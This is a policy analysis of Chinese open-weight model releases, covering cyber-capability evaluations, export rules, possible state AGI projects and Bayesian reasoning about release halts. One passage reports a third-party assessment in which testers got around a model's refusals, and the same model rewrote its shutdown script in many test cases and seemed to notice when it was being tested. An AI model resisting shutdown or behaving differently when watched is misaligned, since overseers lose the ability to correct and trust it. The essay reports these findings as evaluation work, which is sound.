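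Z.ai published the weights after the two weeks, which had given some defenders a head start. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, in a DeepLearning.AI newsletter, contrasts this temporary delay with the permanent registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require from organisations for the models that are best at exploiting flaws. Z.ai later released a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, with 320 billion parameters and an MIT license.

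GLM-5.3 would also have been hard to classify under DeepSeek's policy. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored below both on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a vulnerability into a working attack. The first result would suggest L3 and the second L2, so a committee could have argued equally well for publishing the model at the lower level or keeping it closed at the higher one.

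### What outside testers found

On 23 July, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies, released a joint evaluation of Kimi K3's hacking ability. Moonshot published the model's weights four days later. The *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) judged K3 stronger than GLM-5.2, until then the best open model at hacking, but well behind the leading American models.

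One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

The other was a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, which has about 20 computers and a 32-step attack path. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The evaluators concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. They cautioned that the simulation had no active defenders and did not penalise the model for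 setting off alarms.

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this, and Moonshot published the weights anyway. The results were also soon out of date, since K3.1 Pro did far better than K3 on Moonshot's own hacking test only three months later. K3's weakness in July is therefore poor evidence that the models Chinese companies were publishing by November were safe.

DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to carry out a broader evaluation of V4 Pro 0813, an updated V4-Pro. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) appeared a week before DeepSeek's policy. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests itself, agreed its fee in advance and gave DeepSeek no power to change the findings. It compared the model with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Sol and the model's predecessor.

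Concordia AI found that V4 Pro 0813's dangerous abilities were weaker than those of the best open and closed models in every area. The model could help people find and exploit software flaws, but it could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It exceeded human baselines on some biology tests and might help with laboratory troubleshooting. If DeepSeek's committee accepted these findings, the model would be L1 in every area, and DeepSeek could publish it after an ordinary assessment.

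But Concordia AI stressed that lower ability does not necessarily mean lower risk. When testers adapted their attacks to get around the model's refusals, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Adding external guardrails, which do not come with downloaded weights, restored 18 to 47 points. In tests of whether it would resist shutdown, the model rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. Concordia AI advised caution about the shutdown result because the model often showed signs of detecting that it was being tested.

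This shows a weakness in rating models by comparison with others. V4 Pro 0813 could receive the lowest risk level because other developers had published more capable models, even though users could easily get around its safety training with prompts. DeepSeek's ordinary assessment might reveal the problem, but the L1 rating alone would not.

### Mythos and the reaction in China

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software flaws without human help. It found old flaws in OpenBSD, a widely used operating system. Anthropic at first gave access only to organisations it trusted, so that they could repair their systems, and later released a less capable version to the public. If a Chinese company trained an equally capable model and published the weights, defenders would get no head start on attackers unless the company delayed the release, as Z.ai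 did.

Chinese officials do not appear to have said publicly what they think of Mythos. Some analysts expect them to reach the same conclusion as Washington. Mark Witzke, who studies US-China technology policy at the University of California San Diego, told the South China Morning Post (Shen, 2026) that China might find models with similar cyber and biological risks too dangerous to release, "especially in open form". This is an American researcher's forecast, so it is weak evidence of what officials in Beijing think.

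The commerce ministry's talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai are better evidence, because they began within about two months of the announcement. The Center for a New American Security (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that the options included barring public releases altogether. Cheung and Wang report that officials also raised the possibility of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law. This suggests the ministry feared losing valuable technology to foreigners, a fear it could have had without Mythos.

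Official concern about open models is also older than Mythos, though Mythos may have made it more urgent. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) described a Chinese standards roadmap that showed growing worry about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control. Xi warned of loss of control at a January 2026 Politburo study session on future technologies, as a contributor to DigiChina's forum pointed out. In September, China's AI regulator raised both loss of control and the use of AI in biology as risks, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*.

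The release of GLM-5.3 partly tested whether Beijing would tolerate a comparable open model. Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 outperformed Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model, on a key cybersecurity benchmark. GLM-5.3's weights became public two weeks later. One benchmark result doesn't show that the two models are equal, and GLM-5.3 was weaker at building working attacks. Still, Chinese officials had two weeks' notice that a model with serious hacking skills would soon be available to everyone, and they let the release go ahead.

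In the same newsletter, Gabriel Wagner published an essay on 30 September about how China weighs the risks and benefits of open models. A month later, he and Erik Lindblad described the October export draft as "not the end of open weight".

### What might change officials' minds

Webster considers four developments that could lead Beijing to stop open releases. Webster thinks dissidents using open models to evade censorship and organise against the Communist Party are an unlikely trigger, though people often suggest it. Chinese internet users pass through several layers of identity checks and surveillance before they can reach a large audience, so the authorities could probably trace such an effort whether or not it used AI. Developers also train political limits into the weights. Even without those limits, running the most capable models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth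 of hardware. Webster argues that discontent strong enough to overcome these obstacles would threaten the Party without AI.

Webster finds it entirely possible that cyberattacks could lead officials to act. Criminals or hostile states might use a Chinese model against Chinese systems. If they used it for a catastrophic attack elsewhere, China could face the kind of blame it received over the Covid pandemic. But Webster sees two reasons why a more capable model might not be enough. First, China was already very exposed to foreign espionage and sabotage, so a stronger model changes the form of a danger officials have lived with for years. Second, attackers need more than a model. Anthropic's discoveries with Mythos also took skilled security experts and a great deal of computing power. Beijing would therefore have most to fear from attackers who wanted to harm China and lacked only a better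 model to do it.

An engineer at Z.ai made a similar argument to Cheung and Wang. The engineer said that most people could not run the largest models at a scale that would threaten China, and that the United States could but already had stronger models. This argument was more convincing in July, when the interview took place, than it is now. V4.1-Flash, one of DeepSeek's smaller models, later outscored the released version of K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's hacking test. If small models keep getting better at hacking, the cost of hardware will stop fewer attackers.

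Some Chinese scholars would restrict releases before any attack happens. Huang Li proposes a list of models that developers may not publish, including any whose weights someone could use to find system vulnerabilities or work out how to make biological or chemical weapons. Taken literally, the vulnerability rule would already have blocked GLM-5.3, since Z.ai advertised that its models had found more than 2,400 flaws. A workable version would need a threshold, and officials would face the same measurement problems as DeepSeek's committee.

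Biological and chemical weapons are the third possible trigger. Webster imagines someone demonstrating, ideally in a laboratory, that a language model could help create a new pathogen, which would get leaders' attention. Even then, officials could respond without banning open weights. They could require developers to remove dangerous material from the training data or train models to refuse requests for help with such weapons, and China's AI regulations already cover several stages of development. Experts disagree about how well these measures work, but Webster argues that Beijing might consider them sufficient.

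Officials also have a security reason to keep some models open. Ministries, banks and the armed forces can run a model offline on classified data only if they have its weights. With a closed model, even a Chinese one, they would depend on a company that could cut off the service. Beijing could instead order developers to hand over weights privately, but publication gives every local government and state bank the same independence without separate negotiations.

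The fourth possibility is an accident or misbehaviour involving an AI system, most likely an American one. Leading Chinese models trail American ones by several months, and Chinese experts told Webster that the Americans would therefore probably encounter any extraordinary danger first. Officials may think they can let releases continue and still have time to block the next one. They could also learn from the American response and decide that specific safeguards are enough.

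This strategy depends on Chinese models lagging. If they caught up, a company could publish a dangerous model before anyone had seen the danger elsewhere. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations suggested to Webster that a major incident could lead Beijing to stop the most advanced open releases. Webster adds that officials would not necessarily stop less advanced ones.

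## Whether a state AGI project would end open-weight releases

A state project that pooled companies' researchers and chips to build AGI would probably keep its strongest model private. Chinese developers could still publish weaker models, because most of the reasons for withholding the best one do not apply to a model that others have already matched. The argument that a state project would end the strongest releases has four premises:

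1. China's leaders come to see the strongest AI model as a decisive strategic asset.
2. Publishing it would then give rivals more than it would earn China.
3. A single project contains no competing companies that need fame, users or investors.
4. The state can enforce secrecy.

If all four premises hold, the strongest models stay private. *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (Fedasiuk 2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, similarly concludes that China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain freely downloadable. Other writers support individual premises, and some of them doubt that a full state takeover will happen.

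### Two published scenarios

The best-known description of such a project is a fictional scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), in which China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power and trails the leading American company by six months. In mid-2026 China's leader, who had been suspicious of software companies, begins to nationalise AI research. Companies at first share only ideas, but by the end of the year they share model weights and divide tasks among their data centers. Over time the best researchers join a collective led by the fictional company DeepCent, and they eventually move into guarded offices and housing beside a nuclear power plant, where the state is building a huge data center.

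No such merger had become public by December 2026. The chapter on nationalisation also does not cover what happens to open-weight releases, so the scenario helps more with picturing the project than with predicting whether it would release its weights.

*China's Mythos Moment*, written in July 2026 by the staff of ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, is mainly about releases. It describes three scenarios in which Z.ai trains GLM 6, a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. In the first, Z.ai publishes the weights within hours. In the second, ministries and large state companies get the model first, and the public later receives a weakened open version. In the third, the state keeps the full model, Z.ai releases a weakened one, and regulators stop other companies from publishing their weights. Those companies also hand over much of their computing power, which makes the third scenario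 the closest to a state AGI project.

### How decisive leaders think the strongest model is

ChinaTalk's Irene Zhang argues that if Beijing believes AI will shape national power as nuclear weapons did, it is probably already tempted to develop AI in secret. Zhang's colleague Jordan Schneider adds that Xi likes "assassin's maces", a Chinese term for hidden weapons that can defeat a stronger opponent. Tan makes the milder claim that Beijing now treats AI as a strategic technology and national resource. Jamison (2026), in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, infers from the July reports of export talks that China appears to be choosing to guard its advantage instead of spreading it.

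Beijing has acted to keep AI companies within its reach. It ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a Chinese-founded AI start-up based in Singapore, and began investigating whether start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export rules. But governments protect many technologies they do not consider decisive. The October draft added solar technology to the same catalogue as large models and offered automatic licences for open-weight releases, which fits poorly with Jamison's reading.

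Chinese policy mostly treats AI as something to use throughout the economy. Luong explains that official documents use the term "general AI", which differs in emphasis from the American idea of AGI. American definitions compare a system with human intelligence. The Chinese term also refers to systems with broad abilities, but policy focuses on goals such as raising factory productivity and favours models adapted to particular industries. Leaders who think this way would care more about thousands of factories using adequate models than about one model that outperforms all others. State spending fits this priority, since the state has invested hundreds of billions in chip hardware but given AI labs very limited support, according to ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* (April 2026).

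This is good evidence that Beijing has not yet adopted the strong version of the premise. It is weaker evidence about what a state AGI project would do, because leaders would almost certainly change their minds before starting one. In *AI 2027*, too, the leader changes course only after hawks in the Party warn that China cannot ignore the race to AGI. A government that had just taken half the country's AI chips away from other uses would presumably want to protect the resulting model.

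### What a country gives away when it trails

A country that is behind can publish its best model without giving its leading rival much. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third at its release in an overall comparison by the evaluator Artificial Analysis, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Xinhua. Those two companies could study K3's design for ways to save computing power, but they already had better models. Fortune (2026) reports that DeepSeek estimated its own V4 to be three to six months behind the frontier. Webster applies the same reasoning to security, noting that the American government can already use a model like Mythos.

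The trailing country meanwhile gains users and puts pressure on the leader's prices. Taipei Times (2026) reports that Cursor, an American coding start-up valued at $29.3 billion, built its Composer 2 model partly on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. It also cites an estimate by a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that about 80% of the companies that pitch to the firm and use open-source AI use Chinese models. This is one investor's estimate, and it excludes start-ups that use closed models. Still, these are the customers American developers would most like to have, and the newspaper's columnist argues that giving up the open strategy could hurt China more than keeping it.

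A release could still help criminals and smaller hostile governments that have no access to a model like Mythos. One writer in ChinaTalk's discussion suggests that China's state-owned companies might be among the first victims, because their cybersecurity is notoriously poor.

The case for releasing weights weakens as China catches up. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China’s open source AI* describes how Kimi K3 surprised many people in Washington and Silicon Valley, who had thought China might need more than a year to match Mythos. Models have uneven abilities, as GLM-5.3's mixed hacking results showed, so a country can be ahead in one dangerous skill while it is behind overall. Publishing the weights would give that skill away, whereas American developers would gain little from downloading a Chinese model that only equaled theirs at everything.

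If China took a clear lead, publishing its best model would give away that lead, and the United States could make more use of the model. Liang Wenfeng estimates that the United States has 20 times as much computing power as China. Suppose a Chinese project built a model that could do AI research by itself and had enough chips to run 10,000 copies. If American developers downloaded the model and devoted the same share of their chips to it, they could run about 200,000 copies. The country with less computing power therefore has a particularly strong reason not to share a model that can speed up research.

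A model that is very good at hacking would also lose much of its military value if its weights were released. Attackers rely on flaws that their targets have not repaired, and the targets could use the same model to find and repair them. Schneider argues that this loss would fall on China's security services, while the benefits of openness, such as good publicity, are spread so widely that no institution would fight as hard for them. In ChinaTalk's third story, the foreign ministry and the industry ministry both argue for releasing GLM 6 and lose to the security services. The scene is invented, but it plausibly shows how the government could reject a policy that benefits the country as a whole.

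*Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, published in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's The Strategist, accepts that withholding frontier models could make sense if China overtook the United States. That condition is mostly unmet today, since Hugging Face's autumn estimate put China two to five months behind, but a successful state project would meet it. A project founded because China was behind, as in *AI 2027*, would at first have a lagging developer's reasons to release its weights, but would lose those reasons as its models improved.

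### Whether a project without competitors would publish

Start-ups publish model weights partly to get noticed. In April, ChinaTalk expected some Chinese companies to keep publishing models slightly below the country's best, provided the industry did not consolidate much further. If one project absorbed those companies, they would no longer need to impress investors. In the newsletter's later story about a secret GLM 6, a lucrative state contract replaces the income Z.ai might have earned by attracting users.

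However, competition also gives companies reasons to keep models closed. In May 2026, technicians at Moonshot told a visiting writer for The Strategist that their research team favoured open models because of what openness let them build, while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue of closed ones. Tencent sells its flagship Hunyuan models only through its cloud service. In April, after Alibaba and Z.ai launched closed models, ChinaTalk concluded that the need for money was pushing the whole industry towards closed releases. By the end of August both companies had published the weights of new flagships, so the commercial pressure was weaker than the article suggested, or at least easier to resist.

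A state-funded project would not need the publicity or the sales, so its publication policy would depend on what the state wanted. The state might well want prestige. Two days after Moonshot published K3's weights, Xinhua, the state news agency, presented Chinese open models as a way to close the "intelligence gap" for poorer countries. It criticised Western companies for a closed approach that lets a few firms and nations monopolise AI. If a state project kept all its models private, foreign governments could make the same complaint about China. The Strategist cites Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who thinks the Party gains too much politically from open source to give it up.

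The state could pay for more open releases than companies can afford. Schneider sees no coordinated national strategy today to undercut Western AI companies with free models, but thinks one may be emerging. Such a strategy would cost far less than China has already spent on its car, solar and chip industries. Takshashila estimates that training a frontier open-weight model costs $200 million, so five a year would cost a billion dollars. ChinaTalk's April article expressed doubt that the state would fund open models at all, and there is still no public programme to do so.

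Prestige does not require publishing the strongest model, though. China's nuclear and satellite programme, known as "Two Bombs, One Satellite", impressed the world while the state kept the engineering secret. In 1970 the satellite broadcast a patriotic song that radio operators abroad could pick up. An AGI project could win similar attention by solving a famous scientific problem or letting foreigners use the model through an API. Publishing its second-best model would also earn goodwill with little sacrifice.

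### What the state would have to keep secret

Keeping a model's weights private is fairly easy. ByteDance does it as part of its ordinary business, without needing to hide that its models exist. Keeping the training methods secret is harder because researchers remember them, and hiding the whole project is harder still.

Zhang thinks even a hidden project is more feasible than people assume. Nobody outside China knows with confidence how much AI computing power the country has. Satellite images can show a data centre but not which chips are inside or how heavily they are used. A secret project would also be hard to pick out among the many companies training models. China has experience with secret projects. Some scientists on the nuclear and satellite programme could not describe their work in public until decades later, and under Mao's "Third Front" the state built secret cities in the remote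 west to protect its defence industry.

Staffing would be the weak point of a secret state project. Zhang describes China's top AI researchers as a small, close-knit group, many of whom have lived overseas. Beijing may not trust all of them with secret work, but it has few others to choose from. In ChinaTalk's third story, the state therefore takes over part of Z.ai instead of building a new laboratory, vets the researchers and makes them surrender their passports. Private AI companies already limit travel, which would make such a step easier. But officials have had trouble keeping even their own discussions private. The commerce ministry's closed-door talks with AI companies reached the press within weeks.

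Secrecy would also slow the research, because scientists who cannot publish or attend conferences receive less criticism and have more trouble recruiting good colleagues. Schneider expects Xi to tighten regulation and make minority state investments rather than fully nationalise the labs. Schneider thinks Xi's earlier crackdown on technology companies taught the leadership that it cannot rely on the state to produce the breakthroughs needed to keep up.

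Companies outside the project could also release strong models. Suppose the state merged DeepSeek and Z.ai but left Moonshot independent. Even if the project kept its own model secure, Moonshot might train a comparable one a few months later and publish it. In ChinaTalk's story about staged access, other Chinese companies catch up while regulators are still deciding who may use GLM 6. To prevent this, the state would have to absorb every capable developer or forbid the rest to publish strong models. It could issue such a ban without creating a project, so the fourth premise depends more on control over releases than on consolidation.

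### Possession versus publication

One argument against a halt to open-weight releases is that the Chinese government itself needs them. Chinese legal scholars cited by Cheung and Wang warn that a ministry using a foreign closed model sends its data abroad and cannot inspect the system. Even a Chinese provider could end its service, so Cheung and Wang conclude that officials need their own copy of the weights.

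A ministry can possess a model's weights without anyone publishing them. Z.ai could copy the files onto the ministry's servers under a confidential contract. The ministry could then disconnect the servers from the internet, test the model and train it further on secret documents. If Z.ai later went bankrupt or fell out with the government, the model would keep working. In ChinaTalk's third story, the government uses GLM 6 in this way, including for defence.

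The October draft export rules also separate the two. They would ban exports of defence and government agents, and of models trained on core data, which shows that the ministries expect Chinese institutions to have such systems and keep them from everyone abroad.

Publication is still more convenient when very many organisations need a model, and outside engineers will already have found many of a published model's faults. Private copies also become harder to protect as their number grows, and a single leak could make the weights available everywhere. If each organisation holding a secret model had a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 10% with 10 organisations and 63% with 100.

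The state could therefore give its strongest model to the army and a few ministries, but could not safely give it to every local office. Those offices would need an open model or one whose leak would matter less. This gives Beijing a reason to keep some good open models available, though models well below the best would meet the offices' needs.

### Four possible outcomes

Under different conditions, a state AGI project could stop open-weight releases entirely, limit them to older models, delay them or leave them unchanged.

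| Outcome | What would have to be true | Closest Chinese precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Full halt | Leaders consider even ordinary models too valuable or dangerous to share, care little about prestige from releases, and control every developer | None among the main open-weight developers |
| Strongest model withheld, older ones published | The strongest model is decisive, publishing it costs more than it earns, and no other Chinese developer may publish an equal | Baidu keeps Ernie 5.0 closed and has published older generations |
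| Delayed publication | Publishing is costly at first, but the cost falls as defenders prepare or rivals catch up | Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks |
| No change | Leaders do not see the model as decisive, or think publishing it earns more than it costs | Moonshot published Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro within two weeks of launch |

A full halt requires all four premises, and the disadvantages of publishing would also have to outweigh the benefits for every model, not only the best one. Withholding only the strongest model requires the premises about its strategic value, the disadvantages of publishing it and the state's ability to enforce secrecy. It does not require the premise about competition, since Baidu has withheld its strongest model while competing with other companies. For a delay, the disadvantages need to outweigh the benefits, and secrecy needs to hold, only until the model is released.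 Releases would continue unchanged if leaders rejected either the premise about strategic value or the one about the disadvantages of publishing.

In July, the four ChinaTalk writers gave probabilities for their scenarios of how China would handle its first model as capable as Mythos, whether or not a state AGI project existed.

| Writer | Published with little intervention | Staged access | Kept secret by the state |
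|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Aqib | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Lily | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Irene | 30% | 25% | 45% |
| Average | 32.5% | 45% | 22.5% |

Three of the four thought secrecy was the least likely outcome, but Irene Zhang thought it was the most likely. Aqib had raised the estimated likelihood of open publication after Kimi K3 appeared without visible fuss. Lily doubted that the Party would expect state involvement to improve on what private companies had achieved. Lily also pointed out that everyone with enough technical knowledge to advise the government has a stake in the AI race, so officials may hear a biased account of the risks.

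Z.ai released GLM-5.3 a month later. It gave security partners a two-week head start, which resembled the staged scenario, but then published the full weights. Z.ai has not said that officials ordered the delay. This release and Moonshot's suggest that Chinese companies can currently publish very capable models after a short wait at most.

If China launched a state AGI project, the evidence best fits the second outcome, in which the strongest model stays private and older ones become public. Leaders would start such a project only if they had come to value the strongest model highly, and if it succeeded, China would lose the reasons to publish that come from being behind. Prestige, foreign users and the needs of local governments would still favour releasing weaker models. Influential people in China already describe policy in similar terms. In May 2025 Tang Jie, the Z.ai founder, wrote in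 People's Daily that the industry should treat open and closed source as "two legs", with open source developing the ecosystem and closed source protecting national security. Chen Bing's proposal for three tiers of openness follows similar reasoning, which a commentary account run by the state broadcaster was explaining to ordinary audiences by late July.

This remains a forecast about a project that does not publicly exist, and "older" could mean anything from a short delay to a long one. If the project trained a new flagship every six months and published each one when the next was ready, the public would be six months behind. If it instead waited for a foreign open-weight model to catch up, the delay could be much longer, particularly if few foreign developers were still publishing their weights.

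### Ending strong releases without a ban

Even if officials supported open weights throughout, a state project could also unintentionally stop strong releases by taking the chips and researchers that companies need to train flagship models.

In the scenario *AI 2027*, almost 50% of China's AI computing power goes to the DeepCent collective soon after the imagined nationalisation begins. More than 80% of new chips go to the new data center, rising to over 90% by the end of the year. A shorter account by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, sends all new chips there. The remaining half of the computing power would not be free for rival models either because, according to Kokotajlo and colleagues, it runs services throughout the economy, such as recommendation systems for social networks.

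Even such a severe reallocation might not stop every large model. DeepSeek's V4-Pro needed roughly 10^25 operations for its main training. An Nvidia H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. About 3,200 H100s could repeat the training in three months. *AI 2027* puts China's supply at the equivalent of 3 million H100s in mid-2026, up from 1.5 million a year earlier. If China kept adding 1.5 million a year and the project took 90% of the new chips, other users would still receive 150,000 a year, enough in theory for more than 40 such training runs at once.

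Companies need many more chips than the final training run requires, because they also run experiments that fail, train their models further by reinforcement learning and serve customers. Frontier models would also keep improving. If a company could still train a model like V4-Pro in 2028, the model would be useful but probably far behind the project's best. A chip shortage would therefore make published models fall behind before it stopped companies from releasing them.

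Losing researchers could do more damage. China has a limited number of people who have led the training of a frontier model, and a company that lost them could not replace them by spending more money. In ChinaTalk's third story, regulators recruit star researchers from other companies for "national development consultation", while the state persuades those companies to sign away computing power in China and Southeast Asia. Those companies' models then improve only slowly. State-backed laboratories that publish weights would also suffer if they depended on private companies for a base model, as Shanghai AI Laboratory did when it built Intern-S1 on Qwen.

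The effect would take time to appear. In *AI 2027*, companies spend the first months finishing work they had already begun, so the last strong open models could come out well after the project started. The effect would also depend heavily on the project's size. A project that took a tenth of the country's new chips and a few dozen researchers would leave most developers able to train new flagships. A project as large as the one in *AI 2027* would leave them mainly with small models and updates to old ones.

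## What a halt in releases would tell outside observers

If Chinese developers stopped publishing the weights of their strongest models, many people abroad would suspect a secret state project to build AGI. A halt would usually be only weak evidence of one, because more ordinary causes could also explain it. The halt would also make the suspicion harder to check, because outsiders would lose their most direct way of measuring Chinese models.

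### When silence is evidence

An event is evidence for an explanation if it is more likely when the explanation is true than when it is false. A secret project might well lead DeepSeek to keep its next model closed, but if DeepSeek would probably have done so anyway, an observer learns almost nothing from the decision about whether such a project exists.

In early 1942, Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving as an air force lieutenant, noticed that physicists in the United States, Britain and Germany had gone quiet about nuclear fission. In April he wrote to Stalin, urging the Soviet Union to build a uranium bomb without delay. Flerov was right that governments were hiding something, but he could not tell from the silence how far each of them had got. The United States tested a bomb just over three years later, while Germany never came close to building one.

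Flerov's inference was fairly strong because academic physicists normally want to publish. Chinese AI companies have many more reasons to stop.

### Five explanations for a halt

A halt in releases could be the result of a state AGI project, but a security rule could also stop them while leaving every company's staff and chips in place. ChinaTalk's first story about the imaginary GLM 6 ends with such a rule. Officials decide that the model is not dangerous enough to suppress, but they treat it as the upper limit for unsupervised releases and begin checking later models for hacking ability before licensing them.

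Companies could also stop releasing open weights for commercial reasons, as Alibaba did for a time with Qwen 3.7, according to The Strategist. Alex He (2026), in *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?*, argues that Chinese firms may have stronger incentives to protect their weights, staff and intellectual property once they close the gap with American firms. Several companies might reach that point in the same year, so releases could stop across the industry without any order from Beijing.

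A shortage of computing power can make a company more or less likely to release open-weight models. It made publishing Kimi K3 more attractive to Moonshot, but a company with too few chips to train its next flagship has no new model to publish or sell.

The last possible explanation for a halt is that Beijing is bargaining with Washington. After Kimi K3 appeared, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions over distillation, according to the Trivium China Podcast. Beijing could respond to sanctions by holding back models that American companies use, or it could offer to restrict dangerous releases in return for chips. This explanation is speculative, but such bargaining would be a natural use of the power Beijing is now acquiring through its export rules.

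### A worked example

These probabilities are invented to show how the reasoning works. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that China has a secret AGI project. Out of 1,000 imaginary worlds that fit what the observer knows, 100 would contain a project and 900 would not.

Suppose also that the chance of an industry-wide halt is 50% if there is a project and 10% if there is not. A halt then happens in 50 of the 100 worlds with a project and in 90 of the 900 without one. Since 50 of those 140 worlds contain a project, an observer who sees a halt should raise their estimate of the chance of a project from 10% to about 36%.

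| What the observer sees | Probability with a project | Probability without one | Chance of a project afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole industry halts | 50% | 10% | 36% |
| One company halts | 60% | 40% | 14% |
| Releases continue across the industry | 50% | 90% | 6% |

If there is a project, a halt by one company is more likely than an industry-wide halt. But a one-company halt is much weaker evidence of a project, because single companies often close a model even when there is no project. In this example, such a halt would occur in 360 of the 900 worlds without a project.

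Continued releases lower the chance of state consolidation only from 10% to about 6%, because a state project could keep its best model secret while companies went on publishing older or weaker ones.

The result also depends heavily on the observer's initial estimate. With the same probabilities for a halt, an observer who began at 2% would end at about 9%, and one who began at 30% would end at about 68%. Two analysts could therefore agree about how halts come about and still draw opposite conclusions from the same halt.

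Suppose that, of the 90 halts that happen without a project, a security rule causes 54, bargaining 18, commercial choice 9 and a lack of computing power 9. The security rule would then be a slightly more probable cause of a halt than the project, which accounts for 50. So a halt can make a secret project much more likely than before even if another explanation is more likely still.

### Facts that would separate the explanations

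An observer would seldom see a halt and nothing else. The accompanying facts would often be more informative than the halt.

| Explanation | Which releases would stop | API access | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| State AGI project | The strongest models of every company in the project | Older models stay on sale, but the best one never appears | Researchers leave several rival companies at once, and the companies buy fewer chips for themselves |
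| Security rule | Models above some limit on size or ability, at every company | Continues | A published rule, or press reports of one |
| Commercial choice | Usually one company's flagship | Continues, with new models | Small models stay open, and the company may reverse course |
| Lack of computing power | Flagships at the companies with the fewest chips | Rationed, with no stronger model on sale | Suspended subscriptions and attempts to buy chips |
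| Bargaining with Washington | Many companies' models at the same time | Perhaps cut for American users | Public demands, and a reversal after a deal |

If only one company stops releasing weights, what observers can infer depends on which company it is. Another closed flagship from Alibaba would not be surprising. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that the company intends to stay open, possibly even with its most advanced models. His reported reasoning is that running a frontier model well and cheaply is so difficult that rivals gain less from the weights than people assume. A closed DeepSeek flagship would therefore have been fairly surprising a few months ago. It would be less surprising now because, as ChinaTechNews points out, the December policy means a model can be approved for online service without being approved for publication.

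The sizes of the missing models would help observers identify a rule. If every company published models of up to 2 trillion parameters and none larger, a legal limit would be the obvious cause, because the leaders of a state project would care about what a model can do and would have little reason to stop at a round number. If Alibaba also stopped publishing models small enough to run on a desktop computer, security would be a poor explanation. Alibaba might have lost the staff who build them, or Beijing might have decided to cut off foreign users for political reasons.

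Continued API access would not reliably show why releases had stopped. A security rule or a commercial decision would probably leave it in place, and a state project could keep selling older models as cover. Observers would learn more from whether the models on sale keep improving. If Moonshot sold a stronger Kimi every few months without publishing the weights, it would evidently still have the people and chips to train flagships, which would count against a project on the scale imagined in *AI 2027*. If its paid models stopped improving too, it might be short of chips or might have handed them over to the state. If it were only short of chips, it would still be trying to buy more.

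Missing research papers are weak evidence of state consolidation, since a company that closes a model for profit also has reason to stop explaining how it works. Stronger evidence would be well-known engineers from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai all dropping off their companies' author lists within a few months, without joining a competitor or founding a start-up. Their absence from conferences abroad would mean little, because officials already limit some researchers' foreign travel.

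Official statements are easy to make, and a government with a secret project would readily blame a halt in releases on hackers. Its explanation deserves more weight if outsiders can check part of it, such as a limit on the size of released models that all the companies then visibly follow.

One informative fact of this kind can matter as much as the halt itself, as extending the invented example shows. After an industry-wide halt, 50 worlds with a project and 90 without remain, so the chance of a project is about 36%. Suppose that leading researchers then vanish from several companies at once, and that this would happen in 40% of the remaining worlds with a project but only 5% of those without. That leaves 20 worlds with a project and 4.5 without, which raises the chance to about 82%. Suppose instead that the ministry publishes a size limit and every company keeps releasing models just below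 it, which would happen in 20% of the worlds with a project and 60% of those without. That leaves 10 worlds with a project and 54 without, which lowers the chance to about 16%.

### The pause of April 2026

Observers also have to decide whether a halt has happened. By early April 2026, four Chinese companies had announced six models without publishing the weights: MiniMax's M2.7, three versions of Z.ai's GLM-5, Alibaba's Qwen3.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro. *Chinese AI Labs Are All Withholding Open-Source Models at the Same Time* (2026), a short article on a website about AI tools, found the companies' statements strikingly alike, with each saying that its model needed more work and would be open later. The article offered three explanations: pressure from regulators, a shared change of commercial strategy or, less probably, coordination.

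The pause mostly ended within weeks. GLM-5.1, M2.7, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek's V4 all came out between 7 and 24 April (Peremptory, *Four Chinese Labs Rewrote the Open-Weights Leaderboard in 18 Days*). In mid-May, the open-model newsletter *Latest open artifacts (#21)* described a month in which all the open frontier laboratories had released something new (Brand and Lambert, 2026). Xiaomi had published a successor, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, under a permissive licence. Alibaba had published a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 but kept the strongest version closed.

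The apparent industry-wide halt was therefore a cluster of delays plus one company's commercial decision. Anyone who applied the example's 36% in the first week of April would have been badly misled, because the event that justifies the figure had not occurred.

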